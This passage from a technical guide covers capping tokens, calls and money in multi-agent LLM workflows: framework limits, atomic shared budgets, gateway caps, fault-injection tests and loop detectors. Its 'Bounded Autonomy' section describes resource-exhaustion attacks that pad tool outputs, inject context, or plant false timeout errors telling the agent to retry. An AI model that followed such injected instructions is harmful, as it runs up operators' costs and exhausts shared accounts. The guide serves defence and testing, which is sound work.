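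If a bound is too high, the designer can make the calculation more precise or tighten a limit, but shouldn't lower the result just because the worst case seems unlikely. Sharing one allowance across the run often lowers the bound. If the research assistant were allowed ten retries in total, rather than one per model call, the bound would fall from 252 calls to 136. The input bound would fall from 1.98 million tokens to 1.19 million, even if all ten retries repeated 20,000-token prompts.

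A 99th-percentile estimate is the amount that 99% of runs are expected not to exceed, given the requests and conditions in the sample. If the estimate for the research assistant were 400,000 input tokens, about ten of every 1,000 runs would use more. The estimate doesn't show how much more, whereas the worst-case bound guarantees that no run would exceed 1.98 million. An attacker or a service outage could also push far more than 1% of runs above the estimate.

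Estimating the 99th percentile takes more runs than a small test usually includes. If a team does 100 independent runs, there is a 37% chance that even the highest result falls below the true 99th percentile. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 299 runs.

Percentiles are also harder to combine than bounds. The designer can add the worst cases of five searchers to get a bound for all five. But if each searcher independently has a 1% chance of exceeding its own 99th percentile, there is a 4.9% chance that at least one of the five will. When the same difficult question makes all of them use more resources, the designer has to measure whole runs to estimate the total.

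The average and the percentiles are more useful than the worst case for a monthly forecast, but promising that no request can cost more than a certain amount requires a bound. The operator can turn the percentile into a bound by stopping every run at 400,000 tokens, although about one ordinary run in a hundred would then stop before finishing.

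## Setting limits and shared budgets that hold at run time

A worst-case bound holds only if the running program enforces every limit in the calculation. Agent frameworks enforce a few limits by default, but these count steps or model calls, not tokens or money, and parallel agents often have separate counts. To cap a whole run's spending, the program has to give all its agents one shared budget and deduct each amount before it is spent.

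### What the frameworks limit by default

LangGraph's recursion limit counts supersteps. In each superstep, the framework runs all the ready nodes in parallel. LangGraph raises an error if a graph uses up its steps before finishing, which often happens because of an infinite loop, according to LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*. Developers who need more steps can set a higher limit, as LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* explains.

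LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* page gives a default recursion limit of 25, but other releases may differ, so it is safer to set the limit explicitly. Where this constant applies, it is also a minimum. The software rejects a lower value and uses the next configured value or the default, so a developer who set the limit to 12 would get at least 25.

The recursion limit caps the number of successive steps, not the number of tasks that run in parallel within a step. One pass of the research assistant takes three supersteps: the planner, all the searchers together, and the reviewer. A limit of 25 therefore allows eight complete passes, whether each pass starts five searchers or 4,000. If each searcher is its own graph, its internal steps aren't supersteps of the outer graph, so the designer should assume that every searcher has a separate count.

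According to OpenAI's *Runner*, the OpenAI Agents SDK limits the number of turns in a run. Tessl's *Core Agents*, a third-party copy of the version 0.6.0 documentation, lists the default as 10. When one agent hands the task to another, the loop continues under the same limit. However, an agent used as a tool starts a nested run. The turn limit is an argument of each run, not part of the configuration that nested runs inherit, so the designer should assume that a nested run has its own count.

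In CrewAI, an agent can take 20 iterations by default and must then give its best answer, according to CrewAI's *Agents*. This limit applies to one agent on a single task, as CrewAI's *What advanced customization options are available for tailoring and enhancing agent behavior* explains, so five agents with one task each can take 100 iterations. CrewAI sets no time limit by default. Its optional planning step also has no effective bound by default, because it repeats until the agent is ready unless the developer limits the attempts.

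Google's ADK limits a run to 500 model calls by default, and setting the limit to zero or less removes it, according to Google's *Runtime Configuration*. The page's code examples include this setting for Python, TypeScript and Java, but teams using Go or Kotlin should check that it exists because the examples for those languages omit it. Google documents that the Java version counts calls per invocation and throws an exception when the limit is exceeded. Sub-agents in the same invocation therefore share the count, but a sub-agent that the code starts as a separate run gets a new one.

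AutoGen has a turn limit for conversations between agents, and developers should set this limit themselves. Hou and colleagues found loops without limits in AutoGen projects even though their detector counts framework defaults as limits, so the defaults evidently don't cover every loop. A team that moves to AutoGen's successor, Microsoft's Agent Framework, has to check the limits again.

| Framework | What it counts | Default | Do sub-agents share the count? | At the limit |
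|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Supersteps of one graph | 25 | Nodes in the same graph do; nested graphs may not | Error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns in one run | 10 in version 0.6.0 | Yes after a handoff; probably not as a tool | Error, or an answer the developer prepared |
| CrewAI | Iterations of one agent on one task | 20 | No | The agent gives its best answer |
| Google ADK | Model calls in one run | 500 | Yes, within the same run | Error |

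Google's default comes closest to limiting the whole run, but it is still loose. If each of the 500 calls filled a 200,000-token context window, the input would cost $1,000 at GPT-6 Astra's uncached price.

A setting may also not apply to every loop. According to PraisonAI's *Execution Config*, some of the framework's internal loops once ignored the developer's value and used fixed limits of 5, 10, 20 or 50.

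### What each kind of limit leaves open

| Limit on | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | An agent that loops forever | Tokens per turn, tool calls per turn and the number of agents |
| Depth | Agents starting agents without end | Width at every level |
| Width | One step starting thousands of tasks | Repeated fan-outs |
| Concurrency | Too many tasks at the same moment | The total number of tasks |
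| Time | A run that never ends | Everything the run can start before the deadline |
| Tokens | Long histories and replies | Tool charges |
| Money | A large bill | Resources without a metered price |

Limits on turns are the most common, but their main gap is that they don't restrict the number of tool calls within a turn. TanStack warns that a single iteration under *maxIterations* can still produce many parallel tool calls. PraisonAI's configuration sets a separate cap of ten tool calls per turn.

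Limiting concurrency doesn't limit width, though the two are easy to confuse. If the planner requests 4,000 searchers and the program runs five at a time, all 4,000 will still run, in 800 batches. The concurrency limit protects the server and gives a monitor time to react, but it doesn't lower the final bill.

A depth limit can also apply to jobs that start other jobs. Bubble, a platform for building apps without code, lets developers limit how many times in a row workflows can schedule themselves or each other (*Infinite recursion protection*). A similar limit would stop an agent that schedules its own next run every time it finishes.

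Time limits protect poorly against fast spending. The ledger agent in Churchill's account reportedly spent $50,000 in under an hour, so a one-hour timeout would not have prevented any of that spending.

Khan tested how well turn limits work as spending caps. An agent in a retry loop had a budget of $0.02 and one of three limits: 20 steps in LangGraph, five iterations in CrewAI or four turns in AutoGen. With each limit, all 30 runs went over budget. Khan had set the model's randomness to the minimum, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and provide little more evidence than a single run per framework. Lower turn limits might have kept the cost under $0.02. The test shows only that the right number of turns depends on what each turn costs, which a turn counter doesn't measure.

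For most workflows, a token or money budget should cap total consumption. The limits on width, turns and passes should be low enough that a run normally reaches them first and stops at a convenient point.

### How five workers overspend one dollar

Suppose five searchers share a budget with $1 remaining, and each is about to start a job that costs $1. Each searcher's code checks the balance before starting the job but doesn't record the cost until the job ends. All five therefore pass the check, and together they spend $5.

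The record may not show the overspending, because parallel writes can overwrite one another, as they can with a shared call counter. All five searchers could write a balance of $0, which would make it look as if the budget had paid for only one job.

Atomic reservation prevents this by combining the check and the deduction in one operation that nothing can interrupt. When the first searcher requests $1, the balance falls to $0 before its job starts. The program refuses the other four when they request $1 each. If the job costs only $0.40, the program returns $0.60 to the balance, and another searcher can start a job that costs no more than that. Total spending can't exceed $1, provided no job costs more than its reservation.

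A lock around the budget check and the deduction is enough within one process. If several processes share the budget, a database can use a single conditional update that subtracts the amount only when the balance covers it.

Khan reproduced the fault with three parallel agents. The budget was 60 units, each a thousandth of a cent, and each model call cost 23 units. In each of 30 trials without a lock, all three agents made their calls and together spent 69 units. The program switched to the next agent while waiting for each reply, so this can happen even in a single thread. With a lock and a reservation of 31 units per call, one agent ran and the program refused the other two.

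The unlocked version overspent only when three calls together used more than the budget, so a test with a generous budget would miss the fault. The locked version was stricter than necessary. After the first call returned its 8 unused units, 37 were left, which would have been enough for a second agent if it had waited instead of giving up.

### A budget for the whole run

The same method works for a run with several levels of agents. The program tracks how much is available, reserved and spent, and these three totals always add up to the original budget. Before a parent starts a child, the program moves an allowance from available to reserved. The child's model calls draw on that allowance, and when the child ends, the program returns the unspent part to available.

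Suppose the research assistant has 400,000 input tokens for a run. The code limits each searcher to 58,000 tokens and each planner or reviewer prompt to 20,000, as in the worst-case calculation. It also reserves 20,000 tokens for writing a final answer if the run has to stop early.

| Event | Available | Reserved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run starts | 380,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| The planner uses 12,000 | 368,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 |
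| Five searchers reserve 58,000 each | 78,000 | 310,000 | 12,000 |
| The searchers finish after using 25,000 each | 243,000 | 20,000 | 137,000 |
| The reviewer uses 15,000 and rejects the findings | 228,000 | 20,000 | 152,000 |
| The planner uses 12,000 | 216,000 | 20,000 | 164,000 |

The planner now requests five more searchers, which would need 290,000 tokens. After setting aside 20,000 for the reviewer, the program has 196,000 left, enough for three. It can prompt the planner for its three most important questions, or start five searchers with smaller allowances and fewer turns.

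Retries need no separate calculation, because a repeated call draws on the same allowance. Depth needs none either, because if a searcher could start other searchers, their allowances would come out of its own 58,000 tokens. Every agent needs at least 2,000 tokens for its first prompt, so the searcher and all its descendants could total at most 29 agents, however widely or deeply they branched.

The program has to enforce the budget where it calls the model. Before each call, it reserves the most the call could use, based on the prompt's length and the reply's maximum length, and refuses the call if the remaining budget is too small. If the budget is in dollars, the program also has to reserve money for calls to paid tools.

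A child that crashes may never return its allowance. If the parent reclaims it too early, a call still in progress could spend it a second time. It is safer to treat the whole reservation as spent until the actual charge is known, as Khan's library does with failed calls, although this can end the run sooner than necessary.

### A budget that the compiler checks

A lock works only if every developer remembers to use it. Khan wrote a Rust library that turns some of these mistakes into compile errors. The budget has an affine type, which means the program can use each value at most once. The code can no longer use the original variable after it gives a budget to an agent.

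Three operations use up a budget and return something new. Spending returns the remainder and a receipt for claiming a refund. Splitting returns two smaller budgets that add up to the original, and merging combines two budgets into one. In the example of the five searchers, a developer would have to split the dollar among them, because after giving it all to the first searcher, the developer couldn't give it to the others.

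The type system guarantees only that ordinary code can't copy a budget, spend it twice or use it after giving it away. The program enforces the spending cap by subtraction at run time, as it would in any other language.

To test the guarantee, Khan wrote nine small programs that each misuse a budget, and the compiler rejected all nine. It also rejected three Rust versions of the unlocked code that had spent 69 units. Splitting the 60-unit budget equally among three agents gave each 20 units, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so none could run, whereas the locked pool had allowed one to run. With 100 units, all three ran and spent 69 in total.

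The affine type's advantage is that a developer can't forget the lock. Conventional Python and Rust versions with a lock also stayed within budget in every trial, and for a single agent, a four-line Python counter was just as effective.

Khan also connected the library to Rig, an agent framework written in Rust. With a cap of $0.05, an agent completed 22 of 40 tasks for $0.0404, and the program refused the other 18. When four sub-agents shared a $0.05 cap, they spent $0.0400 in total, but one made 11 calls and another made two. A shared pool limits total spending but doesn't divide it fairly, so important agents may need their own reserved budgets.

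The program stopped below the cap because it reserves more than calls usually cost. The default estimate, based on the number of bytes in the prompt, averaged 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of about 2.5. Counting tokens with the provider's own tokenizer reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.1 times but added roughly one to two seconds per call. The program returns the excess to the budget after each call, so over-reserving matters most when many agents reserve at once or the budget is nearly empty.

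Several kinds of spending can escape the cap:

- Some models charge for hidden reasoning that the reply limit doesn't cover, so the operator also has to set the provider's limit on reasoning.
- If the program cancels a reply partway through, it may never receive the final token count.
- A provider can add text to the prompt or change how it counts tokens, which makes the estimate too low. An attacker's input could do the same.
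- A budget inside one process doesn't cover agents in another.
- The program relies on the provider's report of what each call used.

Khan simulated a provider underreporting usage, with a budget of $0.02. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions overspent, and the average overspend across all sessions was 14%. When it reported a fifth, every session overspent, by 138% on average. Checking the records against the actual bill every three calls reduced that average to 23%, but this requires the provider to make billing data available quickly.

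None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue of incidents is written in Rust, so most teams will need a lock or a database instead.

### Caps at the gateway and the provider

A gateway, a server that passes an application's model calls on to the provider, can count calls from agents in different processes. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a gateway that limits both the number of model calls and the dollars spent in each session. The gateway recognises a session by an identifier that the agent sends with each call. Sub-agents share the limits if they send their parent's identifier, but an agent that generates a new identifier gets a new allowance.

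The gateway checks the total before each call and adds the cost afterwards. In LiteLLM's example, a session has spent $5.0032 against a cap of $5.00. The excess is trivial for one agent working alone, but it can be larger with parallel calls, which can all pass the check before the gateway adds any of their costs, as the five searchers did. Token limits in Strands Agents, another agent framework, are also soft caps. The framework checks them between turns, so one very long reply can exceed them.

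LiteLLM's counters also expire after an hour by default. If the hour starts with the session's first call, a loop with a $5 cap could spend $120 a day. When a session reaches its cap, the gateway returns error 429, "Too Many Requests". Many client libraries handle this error by waiting and retrying, so the loop could resume by itself once the counter expires. To prevent this, the operator can make the counters last longer than any legitimate run and have the code treat a budget error as final.

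Providers also offer spending caps. Khan lists limits per organisation at OpenAI and per workspace at Anthropic, and an Amazon Web Services option that cuts off a service when spending passes a threshold. Code running on the customer's side can't bypass these caps, so they also protect against faulty budget code and stolen API keys. But they can't limit one agent within a run or add up spending across providers. One uncontrolled run could also use up the limit and lock out every other user of the account, so it helps to give each application its own workspace.

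Before relying on a provider's spending cap, the operator needs to check whether it is an alert or a hard stop. With a hard stop, the provider refuses further requests. An alert only sends a message while spending continues, so it is little use if nobody reads it over a weekend. Prepaid credit can also act as a hard stop, but automatic top-ups remove that limit, as Albergotti found.

Even a hard stop can act late if the provider takes time to add up charges. The excess is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the delay, plus the cost of calls already in progress. If a provider's total is 15 minutes behind, a run that spends $2 a minute would exceed the cap by about $30, while the ledger agent, at its reported rate, would have exceeded it by about $12,500. The operator should set the provider's cap below the largest affordable loss by at least that margin, and use the program's own budget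 for closer control.

### What happens to a stopped run

A run that reaches its limit uses everything the limit allows and may return nothing. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer called nirgi reports that after the recursion error, the calling program doesn't get the results gathered so far. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows how to stop just before the error and keep those results. OpenAI's *Running agents* shows how to replace OpenAI's own limit error with a prepared reply, such as a message asking the user to narrow the request.

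CrewAI's approach has the opposite risk. The user always gets an answer, but may not be able to tell from it that the agent ran out of iterations. The program should label such an answer as incomplete and list any unresolved questions.

The simplest arrangement for the research assistant is a lower limit that ends the run properly and a higher one in case the lower one fails. Three passes take nine supersteps. After the third rejection, the code can run a tenth superstep that returns the findings with a warning. The recursion limit of 25 then matters only if the pass counter is faulty.

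The program also has to cancel any searchers that are still working, because stopping the parent doesn't necessarily stop its children. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends ending a run cleanly at a hard limit, with an audit record and an alert. It also advises containing an agent by means that don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

Restarting a stopped run can repeat actions the run already completed. The research assistant only reads, so a restart wastes money but does no other harm. If the assistant also emailed its reports, a restart could send the same report twice. An agent that makes payments could make the same payment twice.

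Recording each completed action prevents most duplicates when a run restarts, but a run can stop after sending an email and before recording it. Giving each action a unique identifier solves this if the receiving service ignores requests with identifiers it has already seen. Otherwise, a person has to check whether the action went through before the run continues. The restarted run should keep the old spending total, since a fresh budget would let it exceed the cap.

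Limits can also cut off legitimate long tasks. Zhang and colleagues' cap on consecutive tool turns, for example, interrupted all 60 of their longer workflows. One remedy is to allow extensions. The research assistant could stop at 400,000 tokens, show the user what it has found and offer another 200,000, at most twice. The run would then be limited to 800,000 tokens.

### Choosing a limit from recorded runs

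OWASP suggests basing limits on usage data or the expected workload and notes that low limits can make a service worse for its users. It also recommends tighter limits for agents that process untrusted content, which includes any agent that reads web pages.

To choose a limit, the designer needs to know how much each increase would add to resource use and how many more runs would succeed. Suppose a team records 1,000 runs of the research assistant with a temporary limit of ten passes. The reviewer accepts 870 on the first pass, 90 on the second, 15 on the third, three on the fourth and two on the fifth. It never accepts the other 20.

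| Increase in the limit | Extra passes run | Extra answers accepted | Passes per extra answer | New bound on input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one pass to two | 130 | 90 | 1.4 | 1.32 million |
| From two to three | 40 | 15 | 2.7 | 1.98 million |
| From three to four | 25 | 3 | 8.3 | 2.64 million |
| From four to five | 22 | 2 | 11 | 3.30 million |

Every unfinished run uses the next pass, including runs that will never succeed. Allowing a third pass takes 2.7 passes for each extra answer, which may be worthwhile. Allowing a fourth takes 8.3, so most teams would probably stop at three and offer the remaining users an extension. If an answer is worth a great deal, five passes could still be reasonable, as long as the operator's budget covers the higher bound.

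The same comparison works for turns, width and tokens, but the runs must have been recorded under a limit well above those being considered. If the old limit was three passes, the records can't show how many runs would have succeeded on the fourth. The team should also check a sample of the accepted answers, because a reviewer that eventually accepts poor work makes extra passes look more useful than they are.

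Different kinds of request may need different limits. If quick factual questions make up 95% of the runs and literature surveys make up 5%, a limit that stops only 2% of all runs could stop 40% of the surveys. A new model, prompt or tool can also change the figures, so the team has to repeat the comparison after each change.

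## Testing limits and detecting runaway runs in service

A limit that looks right in the code can fail in a running system if a counter resets or a library retries calls that nobody counted. A team can find such faults before release by deliberately making the tools and models misbehave and counting what each run uses. After release, detectors can stop an unproductive run long before it reaches its limits, but each detector recognises only certain patterns.

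### Replacing tools and models with stand-ins

Fault injection means causing failures on purpose to see how a system responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between agents, explains that it makes failure conditions controllable and repeatable. To test the research assistant, the team replaces the search service with a small program that accepts the same requests but always fails, always returns more topics to follow up, returns far too much text, or never replies.

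The models need stand-ins too, because a real model might give up after three failed searches, and the run would end without testing the limit on turns. *RADAgent* (2026), a paper on an agent that processes DNA-sequencing data, replayed the program's real loop with two scripted replacements for the model. One repeated a tool call until the program prompted it to write a summary, and the run then ended at turn 4. The other, which is the kind a test of limits needs, ignored the prompt and always ran to the cap on calls.

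In the research assistant, the scripted planner requests 4,000 searchers, and each scripted searcher requests 50 searches on every turn. The tests use the limits from the worst-case calculation, plus a 30-second timeout per search. Searches in the same turn run in parallel. The reviewer accepts the findings and model calls succeed unless otherwise stated in the table.

| Test | Most model calls | Most searches | Also check |
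|---|---|---|---|
| Search always fails | 42 | 80 | The client library adds no retries |
| Search always returns 50 new topics | 42 | 80 | At most five searchers start |
| Search returns 5 MB of text | 42 | 80 | No searcher's prompt exceeds 12,500 tokens |
| Search never replies | 42 | 80 | The run ends in about four minutes |
| Reviewer always rejects | 126 | 240 | The user gets findings marked as incomplete |
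| First attempt at every model call fails | 84 | 80 | Input stays below 660,000 tokens |
| Reviewer rejects, first attempts fail and results are oversized | 252 | 240 | Input stays within 1.98 million tokens |

A test passes if the run ends without outside help, every count stays within its bound, and the stand-ins receive no further requests during the next ten minutes. The stand-ins should do the counting, because the agent's own counter may be faulty. For example, if the search service receives 320 requests in the first test, the client library is making four attempts per search.

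A count well below the bound is also suspicious. If the run with the rejecting reviewer ends after 84 model calls, something else stopped it and the limit on passes remains untested. The team should switch off the shared budget and the loop detectors for these tests, then test them separately. It should also run the test once with the limit raised to four passes and confirm that the test fails, with 168 calls.

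The stand-ins can test the shared budget by delaying their replies until all five searchers have requested tokens at the same time. If the budget is enough for only three searchers, the program must start only three.

Some of the faults used in testing should be intermittent, because a breaker that counts consecutive failures can miss them. If a search repeatedly fails twice and then succeeds, a breaker set to three failures never stops the run. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* draws its faults from incidents in 1,774 software repositories and makes them permanent, transient or intermittent.

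Random faults are less useful than scripted ones for checking a bound. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes fault schedules in which each tool step fails with a chosen probability, and which a tester can reproduce from a stored seed. If each step has a 10% chance of failing, a ten-step task has a 65% chance of at least one fault. But the chance that all 126 model calls in the research assistant fail on their first attempt is practically zero, so only a scripted test will reach the worst case.

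The team can then repeat the tests with real models to see what users would receive. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool that records an agent's real tool results, then reruns the agent with one of 12 types of fault. The developer can switch on a fix and repeat the run against the same fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used wrong tool output, so a run can stay within its bound and still give a bad answer. AgentCheck sends calls to the real tools once the agent departs from the recording, so a runaway test needs a spending cap.

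### What a repeated-call detector catches and misses

The research assistant's limits allow 12 times the input of an ordinary run, so detecting a stuck run early can avoid most of that input. The usual method compares tool calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that converts each call's tool name and arguments into a short fingerprint and keeps the last 20. This catches a stuck loop within three repetitions, much sooner than the agent's earlier iteration caps did.

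Suppose a detector stops a run at the third identical call.

| Call | Exact loop | Changing arguments | Legitimate polling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search "ferry passengers 2019": nothing | Search "ferry passengers 2019": nothing | Check job 17: 40% done |
| 2 | Search "ferry passengers 2019": nothing | Search "2019 ferry passenger numbers": nothing | Check job 17: 80% done |
| 3 | Search "ferry passengers 2019": stopped | Search "how many took ferries in 2019": nothing | Check job 17: stopped |

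The detector correctly stops the first run. It misses the second, which is making no more progress, and stops the third just before the job finishes.

Comparing results as well as calls helps distinguish polling from a loop. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a call as a loop only if it returns the same result as before, so the checks on job 17 wouldn't count. But many jobs report only "pending" until they finish. OpenHands' *Stuck Detector*, which is on by default, can halt a run after four identical calls with identical results, such as four checks that all return "pending". OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection* lets developers exempt a status-checking tool. An exempt tool still needs its own limit on checks, or the agent will keep polling a job that never finishes.

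OpenRouter lets the developer choose which calls count as the same when their arguments change, for example by ignoring capital letters and timestamps. Ignoring those differences wouldn't match the three reworded ferry searches. *AgentLoop* (2026) describes a controller that measures how similar calls and results are. It might catch the ferry searches, but a similarity threshold could also stop a searcher that is usefully refining its query.

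Long cycles can also go undetected. The same call can appear three times in a window of 20 calls only if the cycle has nine steps or fewer, so the detector would miss a loop through all 14 tools in the attack by Lee and colleagues. A detector that clears its history after each run will also miss a scheduled job that keeps restarting.

A detection threshold is useful only if it is lower than the hard limit. Once the user switches it on, OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* warns after 10 repeated calls and blocks them after 20 by default. Each searcher in the research assistant can make at most 16 searches, so it would never reach the block.

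A breaker with a very low threshold stops runs that would have succeeded. In the *DeLoop* experiments, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the tasks in which it repeated itself, compared with 12% of the others, so stopping at the first repeat would have ended many successful runs.

Repetition also depends on how much of its history the agent keeps. A small model, Qwen3-8B, looped in 29% of tasks with its full history and in 57% when the program summarised the history at 4,096 tokens. Most products would use a far higher threshold, but a team that starts summarising sooner should expect more loops. When the record of the latest call was removed, the model repeated that call in 49% of samples, compared with 3% when the record remained. OpenClaw has a separate guard, on by default, that stops a run if the agent makes the same call with the same result three times just after a summary.

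### Choosing what happens after a detection

A detector can record the repetition, prompt the model to try something else, block the call or stop the run. OpenRouter's detector is off by default. With the recommended settings, it records the second repeat, blocks the third and stops the run at the sixth.

Prompting a looping model often ends the loop. *RADAgent* did this 14 times in six sessions, and 12 of the prompts worked. The other two runs continued to the cap.

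Blocking repeated calls saves little by itself. In the *DeLoop* experiments, a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result reduced the average task only from 15.0 steps to 14.7, and token use rose slightly. In 71% of tasks, the model still proposed a call it had already made. OpenRouter warns that a model can retry a blocked call forever unless another limit ends the run, and the operator pays for every attempt. Training Qwen3-8B on examples of its own loops lowered the loop rate from 57% to 6% and the average task to 4.7 steps, but only teams that can train their model have this option.

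### Other signs of a runaway run

Besides comparing tool calls, the program can save the research assistant's state at the end of each pass (the plan, the sources found and the reviewer's objections) and compare it with earlier states. If two states match, the run has made no net progress between them. In ordinary code, an identical state would prove that the loop is infinite. A model might still choose differently next time, so one match justifies a warning and a second justifies stopping the run.

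A limit on tokens used without progress catches searches that are repeated in different words. The program counts the tokens used since a searcher last found a new source, and stops the run at, say, 100,000. A malicious website can get around this limit by supplying new but useless pages indefinitely. Counting only the sources that the final report cites would be harder to exploit, but the program can't identify these until late in the run.

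The program needs to check for rising fan-out before it starts the new agents. OpenRouter's detector counts identical calls within one turn as a single call, because the model hasn't yet received a result, so a sudden fan-out wouldn't trigger it. The program can compare the number of searchers the planner requests with the number in the previous pass. If the requested number rises from five to 20 to 80, the planner has probably found a source that keeps generating topics, even if the code starts only five searchers each time.

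The last sign of a runaway run is a cost far above that of similar tasks. The operator has to compare tasks of the same kind, for example literature surveys only with other literature surveys. Even then, the cost of ordinary runs varies so much that the system should respond to an unusual cost by alerting a person, and stop the run when it reaches its budget limit.

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, monitors that judge an agent's output or its whole trajectory often missed resource attacks. A circuit breaker can still reduce the resources consumed by common failures, but the worst-case bound should never depend on it.

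### Bounded Autonomy

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, combine budgets, detectors and a recovery procedure in one defence. They tested it against three attack strategies:

- Persistent context amplification adds a 128 KiB message to the conversation after a tool call and tells the agent to keep complete records. The heaviest version does this four times per task.
- Large tool output amplification pads one tool result with up to 512 KiB of repeated text.
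- Error-induced loops replace up to four tool calls with false timeout errors that tell the agent to retry.

The defence is "trust-anchored" because a program the operator controls, called the Host, decides whether the agent has made progress and how much it may spend. Before the run, the Host loads a fixed acyclic graph of subtasks. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't add new subtasks. When a subtask ends, the Host checks the application's own records, such as the status of an order, and ignores what the agent claims. If the check succeeds, the Host issues a certificate that unlocks the next subtask, and it replaces the conversation so far with a short structured summary.

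The Host gives each subtask a token budget only once, so retrying or renaming the subtask doesn't renew it. The Host bases the budget on legitimate training runs, using the 95th percentile of each task's most demanding subtask plus a correction for how far other tasks exceeded that estimate. If the first model call alone could use more tokens than this, the Host uses that call's maximum instead. It adds 2% in either case.

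All calls go through a gateway that reserves tokens in advance and limits a run to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes. The gateway interrupts a subtask if the agent repeats calls, repeats errors or makes no verified progress. The Host may then let the agent resume from the last verified state. Recovery is limited to three attempts per run and draws on a separate pool of 10% of the run's tokens. Nothing refills the pool, so an attacker can't gain more tokens by causing failures.

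The tests ran Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service problems in airlines, retail, telecoms and banking, plus three simple mock tasks. The baseline was an agent with the same graph of subtasks but without the defence.

The published reductions compare total tokens, including those the task needs anyway. Subtracting each agent's consumption without an attack gives the reduction in excess consumption. These are the results for Qwen under the heaviest version of each attack:

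| Attack | Tokens per task, undefended | Tokens per task, defended | Reduction in total | Reduction in excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None | None |
| Persistent context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 65% |
| Large tool output | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | 96% |
| False errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 30% |

Some of the saving came from abandoned tasks. Under the heaviest persistent-context attack, the defended agent completed 43% of tasks and the undefended one 57%. Under the heaviest false-error attack, the defended agent completed slightly more, 48% against 43%. Token use fell similarly with DeepSeek, by about 74% for large outputs, but the defended agent completed fewer tasks than the undefended one at the highest level of all three attacks.

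Without an attack, the defence had little effect on overall performance. Qwen completed 76% of tasks with or without it, and DeepSeek completed 86% with it and 83% without. Token use changed by less than 2%. The effect varied more within individual areas. Qwen's success rate in retail fell by five percentage points, or about two of 39 tasks, and its token use in telecoms rose by 9%.

Recovery raised Qwen's success rate, averaged over all attack levels, from between 21% and 31% to between 55% and 64%. The budgets and detectors evidently interrupt many attacked runs that could still succeed.

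Chen and colleagues didn't test the other parts of the defence separately. The undefended agent had no limit on the size of tool results, and that limit alone might have prevented much of the large-output attack. The attacks were also mild. The heaviest false-error attack raised the undefended agent's consumption by only 22%. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so none adapted to the defence.

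The guarantee holds only if the Host, the gateway and the provider's token counts are trustworthy. The defence also needs subtasks that the operator can define in advance and verify in a database. Refunds and bookings meet this requirement, but no database can confirm that the research assistant has answered an open question. For the assistant, the one-time budgets and the recovery pool would be easier to adopt than the certificates.

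### Tracing costs and sending alarms

To explain a high bill, the operator has to know which user, agent and tool caused each charge. For each tool call, OWASP recommends logging the tool's name, the identity that called it, the session, the session's cumulative resource use, and identifiers that link the steps of a run across agents. In the research assistant, every model call and search should carry identifiers for the run, the user who started it and the agent that made the call. If the searchers share one account and pass on no identifier, the operator can't trace their spending to a user.

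Charging each agent for its own model calls can hide an expensive tool, because rereading a long search result on later turns may cost far more than the search fee. The log should record which tool added each piece of text, so the operator can assign the cost of rereading it to that tool. The user who started an expensive run isn't necessarily responsible, since a web page may have prolonged it.

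OWASP advises sending critical incidents to automatic containment, serious ones to a person immediately and the rest to a queue. For the research assistant, a run that exceeds its calculated bound is critical, because a limit has failed. The program should stop the run and refuse new ones, and the engineer on call should receive the run's identifier, its cost so far and the limit that failed. A run stopped by a detector can usually wait in the queue for review. If many runs stop after reading the same source, the security team should see them that day. The budget owner needs the daily total.

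The alarm has to reach someone who can switch the system off, including at weekends. False alarms also have to be rare. At 10,000 runs a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them produces 100 false alarms daily, and people will soon ignore it.

### Repeating the analysis after a change

OWASP recommends logging new model versions and changes to prompts and safeguards alongside ordinary activity. Operators can use the same log to see when the earlier analysis no longer applies.

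| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Measurements of normal use and detector thresholds, plus the token bound if the maximum length changes |
| Model | The token and cost bounds, normal use, thresholds and tests of reply length |
| Tool, or a tool's description | The execution graph, the bound, the tests and normal use |
| Framework or client library | The execution graph, default limits and all tests |
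| A limit or retry setting | The bound and every test that reaches it |

A new prompt can make runs reach a limit more often, though it can't break one that the code enforces. A new model may count tokens differently or add hidden reasoning, and its normal consumption will differ. For this reason, Chen, Lyu and colleagues fitted a separate budget for each combination of model and subject area. If a third party can change a tool without notice, the program should compare the tool's description with the approved version at the start of each run and refuse to use the tool if they differ.

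### Evidence to request before release

A reviewer who wasn't involved in building the workflow should ask for:

- the execution graph, the version of the code it describes, and any routes or tools that remain unknown
- the limit that covers each cycle and fan-out, and the code that enforces it
- the worst-case calculation for calls, tokens and money, with the date of the prices
- the results of the stand-in tests, with counts from the stand-ins and proof that a loosened limit makes a test fail
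- a test in which parallel agents compete for a budget that is too small for all of them
- proof that the provider refuses calls once spending reaches its cap
- the share of recorded legitimate runs that the detectors would have stopped
- the cost of one complete run, broken down by user, agent and tool
- the name of the person who receives the alarm, and the result of a drill in which that person stopped a run
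- the changes that require a new review, and who checks for them
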